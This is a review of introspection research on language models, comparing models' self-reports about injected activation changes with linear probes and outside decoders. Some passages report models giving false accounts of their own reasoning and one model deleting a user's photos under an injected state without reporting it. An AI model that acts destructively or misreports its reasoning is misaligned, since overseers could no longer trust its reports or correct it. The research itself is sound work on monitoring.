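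*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* tested whether an odd word in the model's own turn is enough to prompt a report. The researchers replaced the model's standard acknowledgment of the instructions, "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread." Without an injection, neither model falsely reported one. With an injection, the word raised correct identification by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11. The models therefore seem to use visible text mostly to guess the concept. Detection also hardly changes when the injection stops before the answer, which suggests that detection doesn't rely on steered words in the answer.

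Another of Lindsey's experiments checks whether models refer back to their earlier activations. He made Claude reply to an unrelated sentence with a word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, Claude more often said it had meant to say it, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector afterwards, during the follow-up question, didn't have a similar effect. So the model's answer depended on its activations before the word, which can't be inferred from the text alone.

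### Injections and prompts that push the same concept

Even if a model does respond to something internal, it may not be responding to the injection itself. In the standard experiment, every injected run is also unusual, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same runs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates these two possibilities by adding a third type of run, called the "gaslight" condition. In these runs, the activations are left alone, and added text in the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

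The researchers first let models report either an injection or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the standard result: they detected a fair number of injections and gave few false positives on ordinary control runs. But both also often reported an injection on gaslight runs. The researchers then added a third option, for manipulation through the prompt. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen-3-32B tended to choose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the standard result with two options and failed with three. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention, so its results provide little evidence about how models tell different interventions apart.

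The confusion counts against the idea that detection involves checking whether an internal state fits the context. If the prompt tells the model to be obsessed with sushi, that explains why sushi is active, so a model that made this check should report nothing unusual. But the prompt probably does make the concept unusually active, and a model with only two options can't report that the prompt is the cause. The test with three options lets it do so, which makes failures there more informative.

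Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options is not enough to show introspection, because a general sensitivity to irregularity can explain it. They leave open whether the models introspect, noting that a model could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. They did not test Claude, whose activations aren't available outside Anthropic.

Passing the test with three options wouldn't prove that a model introspects either. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold. It could detect injections reliably, but it wouldn't represent the activation as one of its own states. They suggest distinguishing such a rule from introspection by testing long activations without an injection and injections that don't lengthen the activation. They also argue that researchers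 will eventually need evidence about the mechanism behind the report.

### What each study counted as detection

None of the six studies uses a linear probe to score detection. Singh and colleagues do use probes as a control when testing another kind of self-report, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels derived from its own activations. Probes given only the input embeddings (the vectors for tokens before the first layer) predicted these labels about as well as the models did, or better. The models could therefore have succeeded using the text alone, without privileged access.

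| Study | Injection | What counted as detection | Use of probes and similar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Vectors for 50 words in the main experiment, plus random and reversed vectors | A coherent answer that claims detection and then names the right concept | None for detection. Similarity to a concept vector shows whether a model represents a word it is told to think about |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Vectors for 500 concepts | Any claim to notice something unusual, with identification scored separately | Linear classifier and regression on the concept vectors, to predict which ones the model detects |
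| *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | Vectors for 821 concepts | A claim of detection in a coherent answer, with identification scored separately | None for detection. The logit lens compares "yes" with "no" at each layer |
| Hahami and colleagues, *Detecting the Disturbance* | Vectors for 10 concepts | A shift towards "YES"; in the other tasks, the number of the right sentence | None for detection |
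| Hahami and colleagues, *Introspection Fine-Tuning* | Vectors for 1,000 concepts | The number of the right sentence | None for detection |
| Singh and colleagues | Vectors for 32 concepts, or prompts that push the same concepts | The model's choice between two or three explanations | None for detection. Probes on input embeddings test what the text reveals in other experiments |

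## Why do some introspection studies leave probes out of the detection measure?

Most introspection studies define detection as something the model reports and don't discuss whether a probe's success could also count. A few come close to explaining why they leave probes out.

Hahami and colleagues write that tools such as activation patching "establish *external* access to model internals" and don't test whether a model can introspect. They don't mention linear probes there, but the same reason would apply, since a probe is also an external tool. Lindsey chooses to study only "verbalized introspective awareness", but he doesn't argue against internal evidence. In a footnote, he grants that a model could introspect without showing it in its answers, as people who can't speak or write presumably do, and that advanced interpretability tools might find such cases.

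In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injects a direction associated with pain into a model, asks the model what changed, and counts only its report as detection. Ferrara groups linear probes on the same runs separately, with instruments that "bound the result from above". They estimate how well the model could report its state if it made full use of the information. A linear probe doesn't strictly set an upper limit, since a nonlinear probe might recover more.

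Several further arguments could justify keeping the two measures apart, though the studies mostly don't spell them out.

### A probe is a different reader

A probe is separate from the model it reads, just as a brain scanner is separate from the patient. If a scan shows a response to a face that the patient denies seeing, we would not credit the patient with a correct report. The experimenter chooses the concept, labels the examples and sets the threshold, so credit for a correct reading belongs to her and her probe rather than to the model.

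In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection in AI as a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation.

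Their experiments show why they want this condition. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual or a "crazy" sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature, so they were judging the text, which any other reader could do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) builds on this work with a requirement it calls "strict privileged access".

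Probes still matter under the third-party condition. Song and colleagues say that a model would count as introspecting if it could infer a state that a third party could find only with a "computationally intensive probe". A third party may therefore use a probe, and the question is how much computation it needs. Once trained, a linear probe on an activation of 5,120 numbers needs about 10,000 additions and multiplications, while a model with 32 billion parameters needs roughly 64 billion for every token it writes. These figures exclude running the model on the prompt, which both the probe and the self-report require.

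If only the resources needed to run a trained probe count, the model's report would not qualify as introspection when the probe beats it. The report might still qualify if collecting labelled examples and training the probe also count, or if knowing which concept to look for counts as special knowledge. Song and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether they do. Either way, a researcher who adopts it needs to know how well a probe that uses few resources performs. She can ignore the probe only under the weaker definition of privileged access, which compares the model with an observer who sees just its inputs and outputs.

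The comparison with a brain scan also has a weakness. A scanner typically measures something like blood flow, which neurons don't use to signal each other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, and the model's later layers compute weighted sums of the same numbers. If a probe can separate injected runs from clean ones, a later layer could too. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue that models should be able to learn to detect injections.

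They tested it by fine-tuning seven open models on 500 concepts to report whether a concept had been injected and to name it. On 121 new concepts, the original models detected 0 to 8.1 percent of injections. The fine-tuned models detected 43.3 to 95.5 percent, with no false positives on runs without an injection.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then examined how one of them, Gemma 2 9B, does this. Vectors for different concepts start out in different directions, and the later layers gradually turn the changes they cause towards one shared direction. The original model's layers transform the vectors in a similarly predictable way, but injecting the changes predicted for the original model into the fine-tuned one didn't trigger a report. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation towards the report.

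So the reply is right that a linearly separable signal is available to later layers, and training can teach a model to report it. But the original models rarely reported the injections, even though they already had most of the computation that carries them forward. A probe's success is evidence that the model could learn to detect injections, not that it already does.

### Why an injected vector is easy to decode

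The experimenter chooses what to inject and how strongly, so she partly determines how well the probe will do. Suppose she adds αv to an activation h, where v has length 1. A probe with weights w then gives the score

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The injection shifts every score by α(w·v). How much this helps depends on how widely the scores vary between clean runs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the standard deviation of w·h is √(wᵀΣw), and therefore

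d′ = α(w·v) / √(wᵀΣw)

The difference between the average injected and the average clean activation is exactly αv, so linear discriminant analysis gives the best weights, w = Σ⁻¹v. With these weights, w·v and wᵀΣw both equal vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which leaves

d′ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Fonseca Rivera and Africa give this formula and call it the signal-to-noise ratio. They assume that activations follow a bell curve, and their detector subtracts the activation expected for the given prompt. If a probe can't do this subtraction, differences between prompts make Σ larger and d′ smaller.

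If the activations have the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the formula reduces to α/σ. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, balanced accuracy is Φ(d′/2) and AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For α = 4, this gives:

| Spread of activations (σ) | d′ | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| 2 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 |
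| 4 | 1 | 69.1% | 0.760 |

A model that reports 20 percent of injections and never gives a false alarm has a balanced accuracy of 60 percent. The probe in the top row looks much better by comparison, but the experimenter could have given the probe almost any score by changing α.

The injection in the top row is small. An activation with 5,120 numbers that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 has a typical length of about 72, so a vector of length 4 is less than 6 percent as long. Introspection studies often inject much longer vectors. A vector one fifth as long as the activation would give a d′ of about 14, and the probe would almost never make a mistake.

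Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so how easy decoding is depends on the direction of v. In the bottom row, the probe's 69.1 percent isn't far above the model's 60 percent.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa predict from their analysis that detection should rise sharply with injection strength. In the fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, it rose from near zero when the strength α was below 1 to over 90 percent when α was 2. They also predict that detection should fail for equally long vectors that point in the wrong direction. The model detected 64 to 96 percent of vectors whose cosine similarity to its training vectors was about 0.7 or higher, but at most 9 percent of those below 0.3.

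This second result doesn't follow from the formula for the best detector. When activations vary equally in all directions, that detector detects any vector of a given length equally well, because its weights are fitted to the vector. The fine-tuned model behaved more like a detector with fixed weights, which fails when w·v is close to zero. A probe trained on one concept would have the same problem with an unrelated concept.

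The formula also describes an easier task than the one the model faces. The probe tests for a single known vector, while the model has to detect any concept the experimenter might inject. Suppose there are 50 possible concepts, as in Lindsey's main experiment, and their vectors are all perpendicular, with α = 4 and σ = 1. A single linear probe for "some concept is present" can use only what the 50 vectors have in common. Its best d′ is 4/√50, or about 0.57, and its balanced accuracy is 61 percent, almost the same as the model's. Running 50 separate probes and counting a detection whenever any of them exceeds its threshold would raise this to about 89 percent. Real concept vectors usually overlap, which makes the single probe's task easier. But the claim that injections are easy to decode by construction holds mainly for a probe built for the injected concept.

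A researcher can also read the activations away from the injection site. The formula applies at the layer and token position of the injection, but later layers may strengthen, transform or cancel the change before the model answers. Rubin and colleagues therefore placed their probe at the last token of the prompt, where they had injected nothing. Ferrara, in his earlier *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, repeated his probe at deeper layers, up to the last one before the answer. A probe in these places can succeed only if the network has carried the signal there. The argument from construction is therefore a good reason to ignore a high score at the injection site, but a much weaker reason to ignore one at the point of answering.

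### Labels that the model never saw

Rubin and colleagues trained their probe on 288 labelled trials before each test, so it was fitted to injections in that particular model and layer. The model was given no examples and had to work out which internal pattern the experimenter's question referred to. A gap between the probe's score and the model's can therefore come from the probe's labelled examples as well as from unequal access to the information.

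Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested how much labels help the models themselves. They disturbed a sentence's activations with either dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, or Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every number. Neither corresponds to a concept, so unlike a bread vector, neither should push the model towards a related word.

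The eight models tested had 8 to 36 billion parameters. At suitable disturbance strengths, all could tell which of two sentences had the disturbance with at least about 80 percent accuracy. When asked whether there was a disturbance, most answered "yes" more often as it grew stronger, and no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 percent of the time when there was none. Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Without examples, accuracy increased with strength in only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt included labelled examples, most models learned to tell dropout from noise, and many improved after one example.

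Those models' trouble was at least partly in matching the experimenter's words to an internal pattern they could already distinguish. The examples couldn't have helped through the text alone, because the disturbances were random and the sentences contained no clue about them. Labels seem to matter less for detection, since most of the models managed it without any.

Unequal training is a reason to compare the two scores cautiously, but researchers can make the comparison fairer. They can put labelled examples in the prompt, test the probe on concepts absent from its training, or train the model. In his pain study, Ferrara trained a small set of additional weights so that the model would report the injected state on 80 tasks, then tested it on 40 others. The model looked back on the same written reply in every condition, so the training could work only through the activations. Success in such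 a test shows that a model can learn to give the report, but not that it could do so before the training.

The objection also doesn't apply to the logit lens, which needs no labelled injections.

### Probes work on systems that can't report

If a probe's success counted as detection by the network, the image classifier ResNet-50 could pass an introspection test. An experimenter could inject a vector into ResNet-50 and train a probe to detect it, but the classifier would have no way to report the injection because it can only output one of 1,000 categories.

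Rubin and colleagues found a similar result in three untrained language models with random weights. They injected a strong random vector into one of nine numbered sentences, without asking the models any question. A probe at a later token identified the right sentence with 31.5 percent accuracy immediately after the list and 21.5 percent after 256 more tokens. Without an injection, accuracy was 11.5 and 10.9 percent, close to the 11.1 percent expected from guessing.

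These networks can't produce a meaningful sentence, let alone describe their own states. Even with random weights, attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so a large disturbance at one position leaves traces at those that follow. When a probe placed far from the injection detects the signal, the signal may therefore have arrived simply because of how transformers pass information along.

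This is the hardest argument for exclusion to answer. A measure of what a model detects shouldn't count an untrained system that can't respond. But the objection also applies to self-reports. Singh and colleagues point out that a model uses its activations to judge whether a review is positive, and nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects on its representation of sentiment. An output can depend on an internal state without being about that state. Their rule that reports an alteration whenever an activation is too long would pass a test based on reports, just as an untrained network can pass a test based on probes. Leaving out probes therefore prevents some false findings of introspection, but tests based on reports can still produce them.

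### When people have to rely on the report

Many people who care about introspection want to know whether they can believe what a model says about itself. Song and colleagues value introspection because it could make external evaluators unnecessary. Hahami and colleagues hope that models with reliable introspection could monitor themselves for deceptive reasoning, and warn that unreliable reports could give false assurance. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara lists three practices that already depend on a model's words: reading its written reasoning, asking it to criticise its own work, and asking how confident it is.

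These purposes depend on how accurate the report is. Someone who uses a model through a website can't train a probe on its activations. Even if a researcher has a probe that detects a state 98 percent of the time, the user still gets an answer that may be right only 20 percent of the time. A detection score that included the probe would make the model look more trustworthy than it is.

But people who oversee models also need to know about states that affect behaviour without appearing in reports. In the pain study, Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials with the pain direction and 16 to 29 percent with a sadness direction. When he asked what had changed, the model didn't name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials. An overseer who relied only on the reports would have had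 no warning. A probe might have given one, so the practical concern is a reason to score reports separately, but not to measure only reports.

### What a missing report leaves open

A model may have more access to its states than its answers suggest. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, then removed them before asking about the injection. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. They then added a document that explained how a transformer could use information from its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. The model and the injections were the same, so answers to the plain question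 had revealed almost none of the model's sensitivity.

Some of the rise may reflect uncertainty rather than introspection, because injections also shifted the answers to unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The effect of the document also varied between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, so the wording that works best for one model can work poorly for another.

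How the researcher scores the report matters too. In one of Ferrara's earlier experiments, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But its confidence in that answer distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647.

Researchers found both of these effects in the model's own output, without a linear probe. So the possibility that reports understate access is mainly a reason to try several prompts and record graded answers. Internal measures can still add evidence. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* concludes that detection is more robust than the outputs show, based on logit-lens results from runs where the models denied an injection.

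A probe is harder to replace when a model reports nothing under any prompt. Suppose a model denies all 100 injections. Later layers may have cancelled the vector, leaving nothing to report when the model answered, or the signal may have reached the answer position without the model using it. The score is 0 out of 100 in both cases, but only the second is evidence of a failure to report.

In Hahami and colleagues' localisation task, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when the injection came after layer 8. They explain that the model needs enough later layers to process the signal before its own computation weakens the disturbance. A probe at the final token could test part of this explanation. If it could still identify the right sentence after a late injection, the signal would have reached the final token in a linearly readable form, and the model would have failed to use it correctly.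 If the probe failed, the result would be inconclusive, because the information could still be present in a nonlinear form or at another position.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara uses a linear probe as a "sensitivity anchor", a check on whether a negative result is informative. The probe can show that the signal was present even when the model didn't report it. His other anchor is a model he fine-tuned to report interventions, which shows that his scoring would have registered a correct report.

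### Separate scores or a combined one

Measuring probe accuracy alongside the model's reports, ideally at the point where the model answers, helps distinguish a signal the model doesn't use from one that isn't there. It also helps apply Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, which requires comparing the model's reports with what a third party could find out with little computation. Both uses require scoring the probe separately from the model.

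Suppose a researcher merged the probe's results with the model's self-reports, counting a detection whenever either was positive. Take a probe with a d′ of 4 that detects 97.7 percent of injections and gives false positives on 2.3 percent of clean runs. If the model reported 20 percent of injections with no false positives, and its errors were independent of the probe's, the merged measure would have a balanced accuracy of 98.0 percent. If the model never reported anything, the balanced accuracy would still be 97.7 percent, so the merged score would barely reflect whether the model can report injections.

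Averaging the two scores would also hide the difference. A probe at 97.7 percent and a model at 60 percent average 78.9 percent, and so do a probe at 69.1 percent and a model at 88.6 percent. In the first case, the model doesn't report most of the information the probe finds. In the second, the model does better than the probe, which suggests the probe is missing something.

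## What happens when a probe and a self-report are tested on the same activations?

Two studies from 2026 tested how well a linear probe and the model itself could detect or locate a change that the experimenter had made to the model's activations. The probe did better in both. In Ferrara's study, the models' yes-or-no reports were no better than guessing. In the study by Rubin and colleagues, the probe's lead ranged from about 10 to 87 percentage points, depending on where the change was made and how far the model's training had progressed.

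### Eight models and three controls

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a preprint from August 2026, Ferrara tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama, Gemma, GLM, Phi and DeepSeek families. While each model processed questions from twelve standard benchmarks, on topics such as school arithmetic and programming, he altered its activations, usually in the residual stream at layer 16. He then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. His software can set an activation to zero, scale it, add noise to it or replace it. Unlike concept injection, these operations don't give the model a concept to name, so the study measures detection but not identification.

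He compared the answers with three controls. In sham runs, the model got the same questions but he left its activations unchanged, as in the clean runs of a concept-injection experiment. In random-perturbation runs, he changed the activations in a random direction to test whether the model detects the specific intervention or any disruption. The third control was a text-only observer, an unaltered copy of the model that had to judge from the visible text whether he had altered the original.

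A random direction usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful one of the same length, so Ferrara tried to match the two by effect. He measured effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the alteration (p) and with it (q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL(p ‖ m) is the average of log(p/m) over all tokens, weighted by p. The divergence is 0 if the alteration changes nothing and grows as p and q move apart. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random direction and the intervention had nearly equal effects (0.231 and 0.234). For Mistral-7B, the random direction's effect was about 40 percent too large (0.080 against 0.057). For the other six models, he matched only the random vector's length, so only Qwen2.5-7B has the control he intended.

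The observer is also a weak control. In the main experiments, the model is asked about the alteration before it has answered the benchmark question, so the observer sees only the prompt. A model can also claim changes more often than its observer without detecting them. Llama-3.1-8B did so by a wide margin, but it claimed changes about as often on sham runs as on altered ones. The comparison with sham runs is therefore the more important control.

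### Reports no better than guessing

Ferrara's main result comes from two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Over 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham runs, their reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, meaning they answered "yes" only 0.14 percentage points more often on intervention runs than on sham runs. He also ran an equivalence test to find how large an advantage over chance the data could rule out, and it put the AUROC below 0.5015.

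That precision is less informative than it looks, because the two models hardly varied their answers. In a smaller experiment with all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" on every intervention run and every sham run that produced a readable answer. Mistral-7B answered "yes" on 95 percent of intervention runs and 90 percent of sham runs. The main result shows that these answers carry almost no information about the intervention, but not how the models would do with a prompt that got them to vary their answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that changing the prompt can make a very large difference.

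The evidence on all eight models is much thinner. Their 508 pairs give a pooled d′ of 0.00, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.04, but the results for individual models are noisy. Gemma-2-9B's d′ of 0.53 looks like modest sensitivity until one works out where it comes from. The published figures match two "yes" answers on 88 intervention runs and none on 88 sham runs. Ferrara replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), here 1/176, so

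d′ = z(2/88) − z(1/176) = −2.00 + 2.53 = 0.53

The AUROC for the same answers is 0.511.

In a third experiment, Ferrara altered attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features as well as the residual stream, at layers 8 to 31 of three models. The AUROC was 0.5036 over 1,113 pairs. When he asked these models which layer he had altered, they declined to name one in 967 of 1,184 intervention runs.

More answers were unreadable on intervention runs (14.4 percent in the third experiment) than on sham runs (11.1 percent). Ferrara normally drops the affected pairs. Counting unreadable answers as "no" instead moves the d′ of the two-model experiment from +0.004 to −0.12. Neither value suggests detection, but the change in scoring rule shifts d′ by about thirty times the advantage he measured.

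GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38.0 percent of runs with a random perturbation, compared with 6.7 percent of intervention runs and 4.5 percent of sham runs. Ferrara interprets such differences as a response to disturbance rather than access to the specific object he altered. But a random perturbation also alters the model's computation, and if one scores GLM on telling random perturbations from sham runs, its balanced accuracy is about 67 percent. With fewer than 100 runs of each kind, this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to limit the negative result to the interventions and strengths he tested.

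### Linear probes on the same interventions

To check that there was something to report, Ferrara trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. He ran 96 questions with and without the intervention, then used 144 of the resulting 192 activations for training and 48 for testing. The probe was right on 95.8 percent of the test activations for Qwen and 75.0 percent for Mistral, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

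These percentages stand for 46 and 36 correct answers out of 48. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 86 to 99 percent for Qwen and about 61 to 85 percent for Mistral, so the probes clearly beat chance, but their exact accuracy is uncertain.

Ferrara also shuffled the training labels and refitted each probe 200 times. No shuffled probe did as well as the real one. His software still marks this check as failed, because its criterion requires every shuffled probe to be within 10 percentage points of chance. He reports that he specified this criterion wrongly. The largest deviation tends to grow with the number of shuffles, so a more thorough check is more likely to fail. The largest deviations were 12.5 and 10.4 points with 5 shuffles, and 22.9 and 20.8 points with 200. It makes more sense to compare the real probes with the spread of the shuffled ones. The 95th percentile of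 the shuffled probes was 12.5 points above chance, while the real probes were 45.8 and 25.0 points above it.

He then kept the intervention at layer 16 and trained new probes on later layers. The probes made no errors on the 48 test activations at layers 20 and 24 of either model, or at layer 31 of Mistral, its last layer. With so few tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, but the signal evidently didn't fade in the later layers.

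Ferrara concludes that the signal was available where the model forms its report, and that the model failed to turn this internal state into words. His method weakens this conclusion because his probes used the average activation over all token positions in the prompt, whereas a model computes its next word from the activation at the last position. By the end of the last layer, information at earlier positions can no longer reach the last one. The perfect probe at Mistral's last layer may therefore have relied partly on information that could no longer affect the answer. A probe trained only on the last position would show whether it did. Ferrara also didn't test whether removing the probe's direction from the activations changed the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that direction to answer.

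The confidence ratings suggest that some of the signal did reach Qwen2.5-7B's output. The model always answered "no", but its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.858 on sham runs and 0.620 on intervention runs. This difference produced the AUROC of 0.647 (95 percent interval 0.57 to 0.72). That was the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara didn't correct for having looked at all eight. A general drop in confidence on any question would also explain the result. Asking an unrelated question during the same intervention would help show whether the drop was related to the model's internal state.

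Ferrara doesn't claim that models lack introspection in general. His experiments don't show what larger models would report, or whether any model can report on its ordinary, unaltered computation. They also have no real delay between the intervention and the question. In 1,344 runs, he asked for open-ended reflections without mentioning an intervention, but these runs produced no usable comparison.

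### Locating an altered sentence in OLMo

Rubin and colleagues compared probe and model more directly by having both answer the same question on the same trials at the same token position. In the prompt, they warned OLMo 3 that its internal processing of one or more of nine numbered sentences might be altered. The prompt ended with "Answer: SENTENCE", and they took the model's highest-scoring digit as its answer, so every answer was readable. Half the injections used concept vectors and half used random directions.

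The table shows results, in percent, for the 32-billion-parameter model, with a probe at layer 24 and an injected vector four times as long as a typical activation. Random guessing would score 11.1 percent.

| Stage of training | Injection | Probe | Model's answer | Only the probe right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | Layer 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 | At least 87.2 |
| Released base model | Layer 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 | At least 9.5 |
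| Released base model | Layer 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 | At least 45.4 |

The last column is the probe's accuracy minus the model's. It is a minimum because the model may be right on some trials where the probe is wrong.

The top row has the largest gap but gives the least evidence about introspection. OLMo is trained on trillions of tokens, and after only 8.4 billion it probably can't answer most questions of any kind, so a wrong answer may just mean that it didn't understand the task.

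The bottom row is more informative. The released model located most injections at layer 0, so it could do the task, but it was wrong on most trials with injections at layer 6. On nearly half of all trials, the probe found the altered sentence and the model didn't. The model did somewhat better with concept vectors (42.8 percent) than with random directions (32.6 percent), and so did the probe (86.1 against 80.2 percent). Rubin and colleagues conclude that a low score at one injection site doesn't establish a general inability to report.

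The high score, in turn, may overstate typical accuracy. They tried many settings and chose layer 0 and this strength because the released model's answers were most accurate there. The injection was also about twice as strong, relative to normal activations, as the one behind Hahami and colleagues' best localisation result.

The probe worked even when the language model had little or no training. It was right 37.2 percent of the time before OLMo was trained, compared with 11.3 percent for shuffled labels. With an injection a quarter as strong, its accuracy rose from 18.3 percent before training to 76.9 percent after 8.4 billion tokens. Rubin and colleagues infer that a change leaves an easily read trace of its location, and that a model could use this trace without any broader ability to inspect its computation. Even the 89.6 percent result is therefore weak evidence that the model could,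 for example, faithfully explain its reasoning.

### Probes that fail on edited text

In the experiment with random, untrained networks, Rubin and colleagues froze the trained probes and applied them to new text. The probes were right 20.6 to 28.9 percent of the time on new numbered sentences. When they removed the numbering from the same sentences, accuracy fell to 11.1 to 12.2 percent, about the same as guessing.

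The network still carried the injected signal, so the probes had presumably learned where and how the signal appears in one format. Removing the labels also shortens the text and moves every sentence closer to the token where the probe reads, so the test can't separate the effects of numbering and position. Either way, new probes trained on the unnumbered text might still have found the location.

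In a related experiment, Rubin and colleagues tested the trained OLMo model without any instructions or question and got a result they can't explain. With no injection, the probe should have been right 11.1 percent of the time, but it scored 14.3 percent just after the sentences and 14.1 percent 256 tokens later. Both scores are higher than one would expect by chance. With strong injections, the probe reached about 50 percent near the sentences, so there was clearly a signal, but 256 tokens later it scored no better than without an injection. Rubin and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from this experiment about how training changes the spread of the signal.

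They also warn that a probe's success doesn't show that the model bases its answer on the features the probe reads. The same injection may leave several traces. The probe might use a slight shift in the last activation, while the model's answer depends on how strongly later tokens attend to the altered sentence. When the researchers blocked all attention from that sentence to later positions, the disturbance at those positions disappeared completely. This shows that the signal travels through attention, but not which part of it determines the answer. They cite Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate self-reports can rely on information that merely correlates with the signal in question.

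### An outside decoder that answers in words

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an outside reader that, unlike a linear probe, answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Its encoder compares each activation a from Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 strongest matches:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

The rows of W_enc are the directions, and b is a list of learned offsets. TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector of the original size. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of additional trained weights. It receives a′ followed by a question, but does not receive the original text or activation.

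The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together to predict how passages of web text continue. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users. Neither stage included injected concepts.

The researchers injected 58 concepts from Lindsey's experiments while Llama processed the message "Hi." They asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts, and they asked Llama what concepts it was thinking about. They used a model to grade the answers, and the decoder named the injected concept much more often than Llama did. The decoder correctly discussed the Fibonacci sequence after an injection of "Fibonacci", but it was sometimes wrong. After an injection of "Dog", it described the idea of a virtual assistant.

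This experiment measures identification and doesn't give a false-positive rate. The conditions also weren't identical, because Huang and colleagues continued the injection while Llama wrote its answers. This should have made it easier for Llama to produce the concept word, though it may also have made its answers less coherent.

The decoder shares nearly all its weights with Llama, so Llama's poor performance can't mean that such a model is generally unable to put an injected concept into words. The decoder's advantage probably comes from being trained to read activations. Another decoder had the same training data and received more information, because it read the whole activation without the limit of 16 concepts, but it named fewer of the injected concepts.

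A decoder can also outperform a self-report for reasons unrelated to access. In another test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for a large prime number, gave it the answer as a "top-secret" hint, and told it not to mention the hint and to pretend that it had worked out the answer. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually claimed to have used a clever method, while the decoder often revealed the hint. Llama may have given a false report because it was following the prompt, not because its introspection failed.

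### What training adds to a model's reports

Of the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report injections, Qwen 2.5 32B did best. Before fine-tuning, it detected 7.9 percent of injected concepts. After fine-tuning, it detected 95.5 percent of new ones and named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time. It gave no false positives in 125 runs without an injection, but with that few runs the true rate could still be about 2 percent.

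To check that his scoring would register a correct report, Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 unaltered examples. He altered examples by replacing the activations of the first three tokens with a random direction. The trained model then answered correctly on all 100 runs with new directions and all 100 sham runs. With his correction for perfect rates, this gives a d′ of 5.15, the highest value possible with 100 runs of each kind. The result validates the scoring, but his main experiments used different kinds of alteration, and it doesn't show that those were all equally easy to learn.

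The architecture therefore doesn't explain the untrained models' failures, but it is harder to say what those models lacked. Fonseca Rivera and Africa studied this in Gemma 2 9B, with injections at layer 28. They predicted the change that each injection causes by layer 41 and added it there directly, skipping the layers in between. The probability of a detection was 0.503, almost the same as with a normal injection (0.502). Adding the original concept vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326, no higher than with no injection, so the report depends on what the intermediate layers do to the vector. The failures can't be traced to a single broken connection, because no small group of attention heads was necessary and detection disappeared completely only when the researchers stopped attention from responding to the injection in all the layers from 29 to 41.

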